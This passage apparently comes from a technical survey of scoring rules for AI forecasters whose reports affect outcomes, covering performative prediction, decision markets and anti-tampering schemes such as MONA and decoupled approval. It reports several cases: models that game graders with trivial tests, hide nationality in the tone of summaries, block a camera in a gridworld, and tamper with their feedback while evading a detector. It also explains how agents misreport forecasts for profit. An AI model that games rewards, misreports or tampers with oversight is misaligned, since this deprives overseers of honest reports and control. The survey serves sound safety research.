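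The final forecaster reads the agent's report, so the agent can influence the forecast it is scored against. The payment for agreement rises as both forecasts approach certainty, because of the same upward bend that makes influence over an event profitable. An agent with weak evidence may therefore pretend to have strong evidence to pull the final forecast toward 0 or 1. Hiding the report from the final forecaster creates a different problem, because the final forecaster then lacks the agent's information and the agent gains by shading its report toward what everyone believed at the start.

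The solution is to have enough later agents, each with its own information, to dilute the effect of a false report. Srinivasan and colleagues give a bound on how many are enough. With warning signs as weak as those in the example, it takes 81 to guarantee that a false report shifts the expected final forecast by at most one percentage point. If each agent's sign were right 90 percent of the time, 11 would be enough.

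These figures assume that the agents' information is independent once the outcome is fixed. Eleven copies of one model reading the same traffic report provide only one independent signal, and they may share a mistake. Suppose a depot has closed, which cuts a shipment's chance of arriving on time to 0.1, but the copies all have an old map and will keep forecasting 0.8 whatever anyone else reports. An agent that knows about the closure earns zero by repeating 0.8 and loses 1.36 by reporting 0.1.

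Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is one equilibrium of a market that traders know will resolve itself. Only an experiment could show whether traders would reach that equilibrium, and the paper leaves experiments to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organizers settled on its final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75 percent of the replication results correctly, but the traders had thought that real results would decide their payments. The survey likens a market that traders know will resolve itself to a bubble with no fundamental value.

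### When the peer takes the agent's influence into account

A well-informed peer can restore the incentive the company was trying to remove. Suppose the company scores the agent's forecast with the quadratic rule, but calculates the average payment from a peer's forecast instead of using the actual arrival. If both forecast 0.5, the agent earns 0.75. If the agent then emails the carrier and the peer learns that the truck has priority, both forecast 0.9 and the agent earns 0.91. The agent gains the same 0.16 as it would under payment by outcome, and the company pays it before the truck leaves.

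If the peer knows that this agent usually hurries its trucks, it will forecast 0.9 even without knowing about the particular email. The agent then has a reason to keep up its reputation for hurrying them.

In the causal diagram, a path now runs from the agent's output through the message and the peer's forecast to the payment. To remove this path, the company must give the peer only information that the agent could not have affected, such as facts recorded before the agent started work, and ask for a forecast of what will happen without the agent. The peer then supplies the kind of estimate required for a path-specific payment. The agent's forecast has the same drawback as before, which is that it ignores the agent's own effect on the truck.

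### Approving each step in advance

An agent that carries out a plan has more opportunities to influence its reward. Suppose it first writes the rules for when a clerk should count a truck as on time, and then arranges the shipment. If the company rewards it for a recorded on-time arrival, training will favor lax rules, because they make it easy for the shipment to count as on time. This is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps its designers would not want.

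MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a training scheme meant to prevent this. It counts only the current step's reward and an overseer's approval, which the overseer bases on an advance estimate of how useful each action will be later. The agent that writes the lax rules gets credit only for what the overseer thinks of the rules.

The researchers tested MONA in three environments where an agent could cheat. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. When trained with MONA, Gemini earned a lower measured reward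 but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Each decision scored 1 point if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model scored higher than this under ordinary training because it learned to describe an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

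The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push two boxes in, collecting a reward for each. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's published data that ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA the rate was zero, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

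The approval in that comparison came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on sample runs. In the best result, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little.

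The overseer also has to judge the agent's step without seeing what it leads to. In another loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used its result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, because the frozen copy responded to tone.

*MONA* warns of a similar problem if the overseer consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it would succeed. An accurate forecast of the reward includes the effects of cheating, just as a peer's accurate forecast includes the effects of the agent's emails.

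### Asking about one action and taking another

An agent rewarded for approval can still tamper with the approval itself. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to remove the incentive to do so. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer to judge the other, and is trained only on that judgement.

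Suppose an agent is equally likely to send a delivery schedule, which the overseer rates 1, or edit the rating form, which the overseer rates 0. Editing the form adds 10 to the overseer's next rating. If the overseer rates the action the agent took, editing receives 10 and the schedule receives 1, so the agent learns to edit the form. If the overseer instead rates a separately drawn action, the extra 10 is equally likely to go to either action. The schedule's ratings then average 6 and editing's average 5, so the agent learns to send the schedule.

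The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples and could corrupt its feedback by moving the blocks that recorded it. The approval rows below are for one of two learning algorithms:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
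| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

With the other algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval and considering only one step at a time, because an agent trained that way doesn't deliberately create chances to tamper. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

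The guarantee holds only if tampering raises every rating by the same amount. If editing the form in the example raises only the rating for editing, questions about editing average 5 while those about the schedule stay at 1, and the agent learns to edit. Decoupling would still work if the agent edited the form less than a tenth of the time, because the average bonus would be less than 1. Uesato and colleagues suggest that weaker guarantees may be possible when such actions are rare.

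### What an overseer can miss

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later success, but the agent still has an incentive to make its current step look good. Letting the agent explain the step gives the overseer more information, but also makes it easier for the agent to persuade the overseer. Decoupling doesn't prevent this if the action the overseer rates comes with a persuasive explanation. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

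An overseer can reward an action only for benefits it can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* says its method would be unlikely to produce such a move. It also recommends against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could usually detect and fix.

The paper also proves that an agent performs at least as well as an expert if it is trained perfectly on the expert's estimates of how well the expert would do after each action. This guarantee is useful only if the estimates are right. Suppose carrier A is on time 90 percent of the time and carrier B 70 percent, but the overseer believes the figures are 50 percent for A and 80 percent for B. The agent learns to use B, and its reward for doing so is the same whether or not the shipments arrive on time.

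### Checking some results against reality

The company could correct such mistakes by settling a random share of forecasts on the real outcome and the rest on a peer's forecast. It must choose the share carefully, because checking more forecasts against the outcome also makes it more profitable for the agent to influence that outcome. The table assumes that the agent doesn't know which forecasts the company will check and can't change what the peer reports. In the middle column, the agent knows that the true chance of on-time arrival is 0.1, but the peer reports 0.8. In the last column, the peer reports 0.5, and the agent can raise the true chance from 0.5 to 0.9 for free.

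| Share settled on the real outcome | Agent's best report when the truth is 0.1 | Gain from hurrying the truck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Checking a tenth of the forecasts gives the agent almost no incentive to hurry this truck, but it also barely corrects the shared mistake. If half are checked, the agent still reports a number far from the truth, and it now profits from any influence that costs it less than 0.04. Raising the payments for checked forecasts has the same effect as checking more of them.

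Checking only forecasts that no one has read, as with a counterfactual oracle, would still reward an agent for emailing the carrier. The company could instead mix in old shipments with known results, but an agent that recognized them could forecast those honestly and agree with its peers on the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest having trusted forecasters go last in a market, if enough are available. This makes it harder for the other agents to settle on an uninformative answer, but gives them a reason to persuade the trusted forecasters.

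A company that uses MONA can also use real outcomes to correct the overseer while still rewarding the agent only for approval, so the agent gets no reward from the later results of its current step. But if the company updates the overseer on recorded arrivals, the overseer may learn to approve lax counting rules, because the clerk's records look better under those rules. Someone has to check whether the trucks really arrived on time before each update.

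## Scoring forecasts that people read and react to

Sometimes the principal has to publish a forecast and judge it by the real outcome. A newspaper that prints the chance of a bank run wants depositors to see the number, and a forecast that assumed nobody would read it would be of little use to them. The newspaper can judge the forecaster only by what actually happens to the bank, but it can still ask for a number that remains accurate after depositors have reacted to it.

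### When a published forecast can be accurate

Let f(p) be the chance of an event after the forecaster publishes p. The forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p.

If f has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point. For a yes-or-no event, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line where f(p) = p and ends on or below it. It must therefore meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of outcomes. Heitzig writes that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used the theorem in 1954 to answer claims that no public prediction of a social event could be correct. If a change in the forecast always moves the chance by at most some fixed fraction, below 1, of that change, there is exactly one fixed point.

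If the chance of an outcome jumps at some forecast value, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct after people react to it. Suppose a dispatcher rebooks a truck whenever its forecast chance of being late is above 0.5, and that rebooked trucks always arrive on time while the others always arrive late. Any forecast above 0.5 is then wrong because the truck arrives on time, and any forecast of 0.5 or below is wrong because it arrives late. Such cutoffs are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

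### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The paper's quadratic score is twice the shipment payment minus 1, which creates the same incentives. The table shows what the fixed points and two other forecasts earn on average:

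| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Among the accurate forecasts, the AI has no preference between one that says a run is probable and one that says it is improbable. If it may publish any number, it scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is about five percentage points too high and is the worst one for the bank.

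The newspaper could add a bonus of 0.1 whenever the bank survives. The best-paid forecast would then be about 0.03. That forecast is much better for depositors, but it is still wrong by about five points, now in the other direction.

### Why the best-paid forecast is usually inaccurate

Researchers call a forecast performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score once its own effect on the event is counted. Such a forecast is usually not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. If a forecaster moves an accurate forecast by a small amount h, the penalty for misreporting grows with h², while the gain from making the event more predictable grows with h, so a small enough shift in the right direction raises the expected score.

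An accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best paid only if it has no effect on the event at that point or if it is at the bottom of the payment curve, which is at 0.5 for the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the readers' response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that any such forecast is both accurate and best paid is zero.

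Suppose a truck has a 0.7 chance of being on time, and publishing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way toward the forecast. An honest report of 0.7 leaves the chance unchanged and earns 0.79 on average under the shipment payment. A report of 0.8 raises the chance to 0.725 and earns 0.795. This is the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, in which forecasters exaggerate toward the nearer extreme. In the paper's second model, confident forecasts make the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems assured, and forecasters understate their confidence. A principal who doesn't know how readers respond therefore can't correct the forecasts by adjusting them all in one direction.

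Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how large the error can be. For a best-paid report p,

distance between p and f(p) ≤ L_f · L_G / γ.

- L_f is the most that the actual chance can move per unit of change in the forecast. It measures how strongly readers respond.
- L_G is the steepest slope of the payment curve, which shows the best expected score at each true chance. It measures how much the forecaster can gain by moving the chance.
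- γ is the smallest curvature of that curve. It measures how much the forecaster loses by misreporting.

For the shipment payment, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the error is at most L_f/2. In the truck example, L_f is 0.25, so the error is at most 0.125. The actual error is 0.075.

The error can come very close to the limit. Suppose the only accurate forecast is 0.51, and moving the forecast away from 0.51 moves the chance half as far in the same direction. The forecaster then earns most by reporting 1, although the truck has only a 75.5 percent chance of being on time. The forecaster gains just 0.005, but the reader gets a number 24.5 points too high.

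In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the distance between the best-paid report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.10 could mean that the forecaster overstated one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven. The responses were simple linear functions, so these figures show that large errors are easy to produce, but they don't measure how often real readers would cause them.

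### Changing the payment curve

The principal can limit the error by choosing a curve whose slope is small everywhere compared with its curvature. For a yes-or-no event with true chance q, the slope of the exponential curve e^(Kq) is always 1/K of its curvature. The error is then at most L_f/K, so the principal can make it arbitrarily small by raising K.

In practice, such a rule pays very uneven amounts. If L_f is 0.5 and the principal wants errors of at most one percentage point, K has to be 50. A given misreport costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. They note that a model trained on such a rule may forecast much worse near one half, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a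 few cents in the other.

The exponential rule also favors one end of the scale. In the bank example, the forecaster prefers a number near 0.9 if the curve rises and one near 0.1 if it falls. The newspaper could use this to encourage the safer forecast, but only if it knows in advance which end is safer.

With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Suppose a shipment can be on time, late or lost, with chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the forecast gives loss a higher chance than delay, the warehouse takes extra care, which raises the chance of on-time arrival by half the difference between those two forecast chances. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which scores 0.44 under the paper's quadratic score. A false forecast of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 raises the chance of on-time arrival to 0.7, cuts the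 other two to 0.15 each, and scores 0.50.

The false forecast moves some probability from a delay to a loss. With three outcomes, every rule has some shifts like this that hardly change the pay for an honest forecast, so a small lie of this kind costs the forecaster little. If readers respond to the lie by making the outcome more predictable, the forecaster gains. With only two outcomes, every lie moves the forecast up or down the payment curve, so the designer can make every lie costly.

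*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* suggests audits instead. If the forecaster for the truck with a 0.7 chance of being on time expects to lose 4.5(p − 0.7)² through audits when it reports p, its best report falls from 0.8 to 0.71. A larger penalty would bring the best report closer to 0.7 but never all the way, because audits, too, barely penalize tiny lies. Combining the audit penalty with a flat fee makes 0.7 the best report, because the forecaster no longer gains from predictability. But the auditor must be able to tell that 0.7 was the right number, and according to the paper, it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system.

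### Training that ignores the forecast's own effect

Developers can also aim for a different kind of optimum, a performatively stable forecast. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have scored better against the chances that this one produced. Those chances are held fixed in the comparison, so a forecast earns no credit for changing them. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are therefore exactly the fixed points.

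The simplest way to look for a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it is repeated retraining, which drew the profit forecasts for company 20 toward 10.5. In the bank example, the newspaper publishes a forecast for many similar banks, counts how often runs occur, and publishes that frequency next time. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.12 after ten rounds, while one that starts at 0.7 reaches 0.88. Starting at 0.59 eventually leads to 0.1, and starting at 0.61 leads to 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 is accurate, but retraining moves away from it after even a small disturbance.

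This is safer than paying for the best score, but no step in the process prevents a bank run. Whether most of the banks survive depends on the number the developers happened to start with.

The choice of training method matters as much as the scoring rule. Ordinary gradient descent takes each recorded outcome as given and, under suitable conditions, leads to fixed points. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, raise the probability of whatever output earned a high reward. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this reward includes anything the output earned by changing the event, so these methods push toward the performatively optimal forecast. Choosing the settings of ordinary gradient descent by total score also pushes toward that forecast.

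Much of the machine learning literature puts low error ahead of stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says that developers usually want the lowest error after counting the model's effect, and it describes stability as a stand-in that is easier to find and certify. For a principal worried about manipulation, stability is the better goal, because a model may reach the lowest error by making people more predictable.

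Retraining doesn't always converge. In the dispatcher example with a cutoff at 0.5, retraining on the latest results makes the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo prove that developers can still reach a kind of stability by choosing at random among successive versions of a model. The training algorithm has to be "no-regret", meaning that its average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model judged on the same outcomes. The result holds however people respond to the forecasts. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even when one exists, and this method avoids that problem.

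Retraining on all past results, rather than only the latest, has the no-regret property here. The forecasts settle around 0.5, and the dispatcher rebooks every other truck. Half the trucks are late, so the forecasts are accurate on average. But trucks with a forecast of exactly 0.5 are always late, and those with a forecast slightly above 0.5 are always on time. The guarantee applies to the forecasts as a group, and any one of them can be badly wrong.

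### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find accurate predictions of social events, however much the predictions influence those events, but shows that these predictions are often undesirable. For example, if giving each bank a 90 percent chance of failure causes nine in ten to fail, the forecast is perfectly accurate. Scoring only for accuracy also means that a warning counts as a false forecast when it leads a dispatcher to rescue a truck.

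Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a single fixed point and it is good. A newspaper with several fixed points needs a way to choose among them. Heitzig says one suggested criterion for the scaffold in *Safety from Honesty* is to prefer the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. The newspaper would then publish 0.1, though someone would still have to define harm.

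Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values instead. In its simplest form, the set is a range between the chance of the event without any forecast and the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. If the chance of a bank run without a forecast is 0.5, the newspaper prints "between 0.1 and 0.5". If it is 0.7, the newspaper prints "between 0.7 and 0.9". The rule prevents the forecaster from steering the outcome, but it doesn't prevent a run, and the higher range may itself frighten depositors.

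This simple form assumes that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. Heitzig's startup example violates this assumption because ambiguity unsettles the founder. The general version of his rule then gives an interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points up to 0.40, which would be hard to explain to an investor. A variant that includes every fixed point gives 0.1 to 0.9, which favors none of them but provides very little information.

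### Forecasting separately for each reaction

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem of missing or multiple fixed points by asking for a forecast under each possible action. Suppose officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half. Distancing keeps cases low, and without it there are many, so no single forecast can be right, as with the dispatcher. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. The officials read both forecasts, choose distancing, and see few cases.

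This works because, in the causal diagram, the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision on distancing, and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the cases. The decision therefore separates the forecast from the outcome. Once the decision is known, the forecast has no further effect on the probability of any given number of cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only the diagram, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the diagram has such a separation. If another path stays open, some response that fits the diagram will make every forecast wrong.

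For the shipping company, the condition might be whether the warehouse frees a dock. If customers and the carrier also react to the forecast, the company has to include their reactions. For the bank, the condition would have to be how many depositors withdraw their money, which is almost the same as whether there is a run. The paper acknowledges that separation may be hard to justify in practice, and its theory covers only conditions with separate categories, not ones that vary continuously. It also mentions a simpler approach from a study of Covid forecasts in Germany and Poland, which looked only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

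Under separation, one round of retraining gives the correct forecasts if there is enough data and every condition continues to occur whatever the forecast. Later rounds leave the forecasts unchanged.

### Why ordinary scores still fail

An ordinary scoring rule may not reward accurate conditional forecasts, even when they exist, because the forecasts affect which condition occurs. The best-known case is a principal choosing between plans, but the problem arises with any reaction to the forecasts.

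Suppose a truck is late half the time on the main road and a quarter of the time on a side road. The driver takes the side road only if its forecast chance of delay is at least 0.4 and the main road's is at most 0.4. The company pays the forecaster based on the forecast for the road taken. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 for the main road and 0.25 for the side road, the driver takes the main road and the forecaster earns 0.75 on average. If it falsely reports 0.4 for both, the driver takes the side road and the forecaster earns 0.79 on average, even though the true chance of delay there is 0.25.

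Making the driver pick a road at random a third of the time narrows the difference to 0.78 against 0.76 but doesn't remove it. The driver's rule is contrived, since it sends trucks down the side road only when that road looks no better. But one such reaction is enough for the paper's impossibility theorem, which states that no ordinary scoring rule with varying payments rewards accuracy under every possible reaction. A principal who wants a guarantee therefore has to know something about how readers behave or measure more than one outcome.

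### Paying only for the gap

The paper's second solution is to measure more. The shipment payment rewards predictability through the term q(1 − q), where q is now the true chance after publication. If the company could drop that term and pay 1 − (p − q)², the payment would depend only on the gap between the forecast p and q.

The company can't observe q, but it can estimate the squared gap from several outcomes under the same forecast and condition. If m is the share of n shipments that had the outcome, the estimate is

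(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for random variation in m, so on average the estimate equals the true squared gap. Suppose the company publishes a 0.9 chance of on-time arrival for two similar trucks. The estimate is 0.01 if both are on time, −0.09 if one is, and 0.81 if neither is. If the true chance is 0.9, the estimates average zero. If the true chance is 0.7, they average 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap.

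In the bank example, this payment is 1 for each of the three fixed points and about 0.997 for announcing that a run is certain. The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, and it no longer prefers 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.6. It also has no reason to choose the fixed point that saves the bank.

The estimate needs at least two independent outcomes for each condition, all under the same forecast. A company with many similar trucks can arrange this, but a newspaper can't observe the same bank under the same forecast twice. Two outcomes are enough to ensure that honest forecasting earns the most on average, but the payments are very noisy. When a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, the estimate from one pair is always either 0.25 or −0.25. A forecast that is ten percentage points off loses only 0.01 on average, and the random error in the average shrinks to that size only after about 625 pairs.

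Like a flattened payment curve, this rule removes the reward for research. If half the trucks have a 0.9 chance of being on time and half have a 0.1 chance, an agent that learns which are which has a gap of zero, but so does an agent that reports 0.5 for every truck, as long as the company draws its pairs at random from the whole fleet. To reward better information, the company would have to check forecasts separately for different kinds of truck, so it would need to know in advance which differences matter.

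### Agents that can do more than forecast

All of these rules assume that the agent can influence the event only through its forecast. Under the ordinary quadratic score, an agent that can send email still raises its score by using it to hurry each truck, even if its forecasts are fixed points.

Paying for the gap removes the gain from hurrying every truck equally, since an accurate forecast earns 1 whatever the probability. But it also lets an agent gain by publishing 0.5 for a pair of trucks, then hurrying one and canceling the other. The estimate is then always −0.25 and the payment 1.25, because one success and one failure are counted as evidence of chance even though the agent arranged both.

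## Scoring conditional forecasts that decide which plan is chosen

A company choosing a carrier asks the agent how likely the goods are to arrive on time with each one. It books the carrier with the highest forecast probability and scores only that forecast. Correct conditional forecasts exist as long as the forecasts affect the shipment only through the booking. But the agent may still earn more by lying about a carrier it wants the company to reject.

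### Forecasts that never meet an outcome

In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, the organizer opens a separate prediction market for each plan, carries out the plan with the best forecast, and cancels all trades in the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A manager wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The current market forecasts are 60 percent for developer A and 80 percent for developer B. A trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80, and the market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast.

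If the trader is honest, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing, because B's forecast was already right. If the trader pushes B's forecast below 70 percent, the manager hires A and the trader collects the reward for correcting A's forecast. The trader loses nothing on the false forecast for B, because B never does the job.

This trader steers the manager toward the developer the market had misjudged, who is also the less predictable of the two. An agent paid only for accuracy instead steers toward the more predictable option. Othman and Sandholm showed this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) with an example that Hudson retells. In shipping terms, carrier A is on time with probability 0.5 and carrier B, this time, with 0.25. The company pays by the log score, using natural logarithms.

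- If the agent reports both chances honestly, the company books A and the agent's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- If it reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the company books B and the agent's expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie gains the agent 0.131 and halves the company's chance of getting its goods on time.

In Hudson's hospital example, patients of a certain type have a 90 percent chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20 percent. If the predictor is honest, the hospital provides the care and the predictor scores −0.500 on average. If the predictor instead gives the correct 90 percent for patients without extra care but claims that extra care would raise the risk of death further, the hospital withholds the care and the predictor scores −0.325 on average.

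Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the principal always takes the plan that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal doesn't have to say which ones it prefers. With two outcomes, such a rule pays least for an honest forecast of 0.5, so the agent prefers the carrier whose chance is furthest from 0.5, while the company wants the one whose chance is closest to 1. The result no longer applies if the company stops always taking the best-looking plan, tells the agent which outcomes it prefers, or scores more than one agent.

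### Giving every plan a chance

Chen and colleagues have the principal choose at random, with every plan possible, and divide the score by the probability of the plan it carried out. If the company books carrier a with probability d(a), the payment is

s(forecast for a, outcome) / d(a).

If a carrier has a 1 percent chance of selection, its forecast is scored once in a hundred times on average, at a hundred times the usual rate. The two factors cancel, so the agent's expected score is the sum of its scores for all the carriers, as if the company had tried each one. In the example, honest forecasts have an expected total of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whatever the selection probabilities. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers the total to −1.479, even if the company almost always books B.

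The company must give every carrier some chance of being used. If it would never use carrier C, two agents who disagree only about C would expect the same payment from any given report, so no formula could give each of them a strict reason to report its own belief.

If the company books A 99 percent of the time, it gets 49.75 percent of its goods on time instead of 50 percent, a loss of one shipment in 400. That loss is small, but the same rule would require a hospital to withhold care from some patients it expects to die without it. The company's promise to randomize is also hard to believe, because once it has read the forecasts, it would rather book A every time. Chen and colleagues concede this about the manager in their example, who would have to risk hiring the slower developer, and say decision markets probably need a more credible mechanism before anyone can use them in practice.

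Payments also become extreme when the chosen plan had a low probability of being chosen. If the company books B after giving it a 1 percent chance, the agent's scaled log score is about −139 when the goods arrive on time and −29 when they don't. A company with a limited budget therefore has to give each plan a minimum probability, equal to the largest unscaled payment it could owe for that plan divided by the budget. If that payment is 1 and the budget is 50, each carrier needs at least a 2 percent chance. With ten carriers, the best one can still get 82 percent, but with fifty, the company would have to give every carrier the same chance.

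Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability that they will choose each plan, and that training a model this way can take an enormous amount of data. A plan chosen with a probability of one in 10,000 yields about one scored forecast in every 10,000 decisions.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding randomization by asking forecasters about something the principal will observe whichever plan it picks. For example, the company could ask what share of other customers' goods each carrier will deliver on time this week. It can then score every forecast and always book the carrier with the highest one. But the less other customers' shipments resemble its own, the less reliable its choice will be.

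### Paying the agent a share of the result

An agent that receives a fixed share of the company's profit wants the company to choose the best plan. If an on-time arrival is worth 1 and the agent gets a tenth of it, the agent earns 0.05 on average if the company books A and 0.025 if it books B. But the payment doesn't depend on the forecast, so the agent has no reason to work out whether A's chance is 0.5 or 0.6.

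In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out how much more a principal can learn without giving the agent a reason to recommend a worse plan. The principal can reward the agent for accurately stating the recommended plan's expected value, but not for predicting anything else about the plan's outcome. The principal does this by selling the agent shares in the plan at a rising price. The agent buys until the next share costs more than the agent expects it to pay, so the number of shares bought reveals the agent's estimate.

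The bonus of 1 for on-time arrival, which tilted the payment curve in the original shipment example, creates such a price list. An agent that reports p earns

1 − (y − p)² + y = 1 + 2py − p².

This is the same as receiving 1 and paying p² for 2p shares that are each worth 1 if the goods arrive on time. Honest forecasts earn 1.25 on average if the company books A and about 1.06 if it books B, so the agent no longer gains by understating A's chances. With two outcomes, the expected value determines the whole forecast, so the company gets all the information it asked for.

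With three possible outcomes, an accuracy bonus can lead an agent to recommend the worse plan. Suppose on-time goods are worth 1, goods that arrive a day late are worth 0.48, and lost goods are worth nothing. A fast carrier delivers on time half the time and loses the goods otherwise, for an average value of 0.5. A slow carrier is always exactly a day late, for a value of 0.48. The company should use the fast one. Suppose it pays the agent the full value of the result plus an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2, based on a quadratic score between 0 and 1. An honest forecast for the fast carrier scores 0.75 and earns the agent 0.65 in total on average, while one for the slow carrier scores 1 and earns 0.68. The agent recommends the slow carrier because its deliveries are easier to predict.

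Boeken and colleagues show that an accuracy bonus is safe if its maximum is smaller than the difference in value between any two plans. Here a bonus of up to 0.01 would work, but it would barely pay for careful forecasting. The company also has to know the smallest possible difference before it asks for the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest the method for choices such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, where it may be reasonable to assume a large difference.

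Good advice can also require costly research, and the agent's share of the profit has to be large enough to cover that cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), looked for the contract with the smallest worst-case loss for a principal that knows neither what information is available nor what it costs. With a single expert, that contract gives the expert half the profit. Suppose research would raise the company's profit by 100. An agent with a 30 percent share won't do the research if it costs 31, so a net gain of 69 is lost. If the share is 80 percent, the company gives away 80 even if the research was free. At one half, neither loss can exceed 50. With n experts, each gets 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a company with three experts would keep a quarter. A company can offer less if it knows that research is cheap.

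Shares can also lose money, and an agent that can't pay its debts won't bear its part of a loss. This problem doesn't arise if the company can always abandon a bad project at no cost. If several experts advise the company, none must be allowed to sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

Hudson's main objection to using the method for AI systems is that the principal has to specify the value of every outcome, which is often difficult. The method can also fail if an outcome changes what the principal wants or the principal's ability to report it. If the company measures value from the scanner log, for instance, the agent earns more under a plan that lets the carrier mark its own trucks as on time.

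All of these payments are designed for an agent who cares only about the money. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who misreports demand for certain products so that their own division of a company receives research spending. It develops scoring rules that keep experts honest despite such a stake in the decision.

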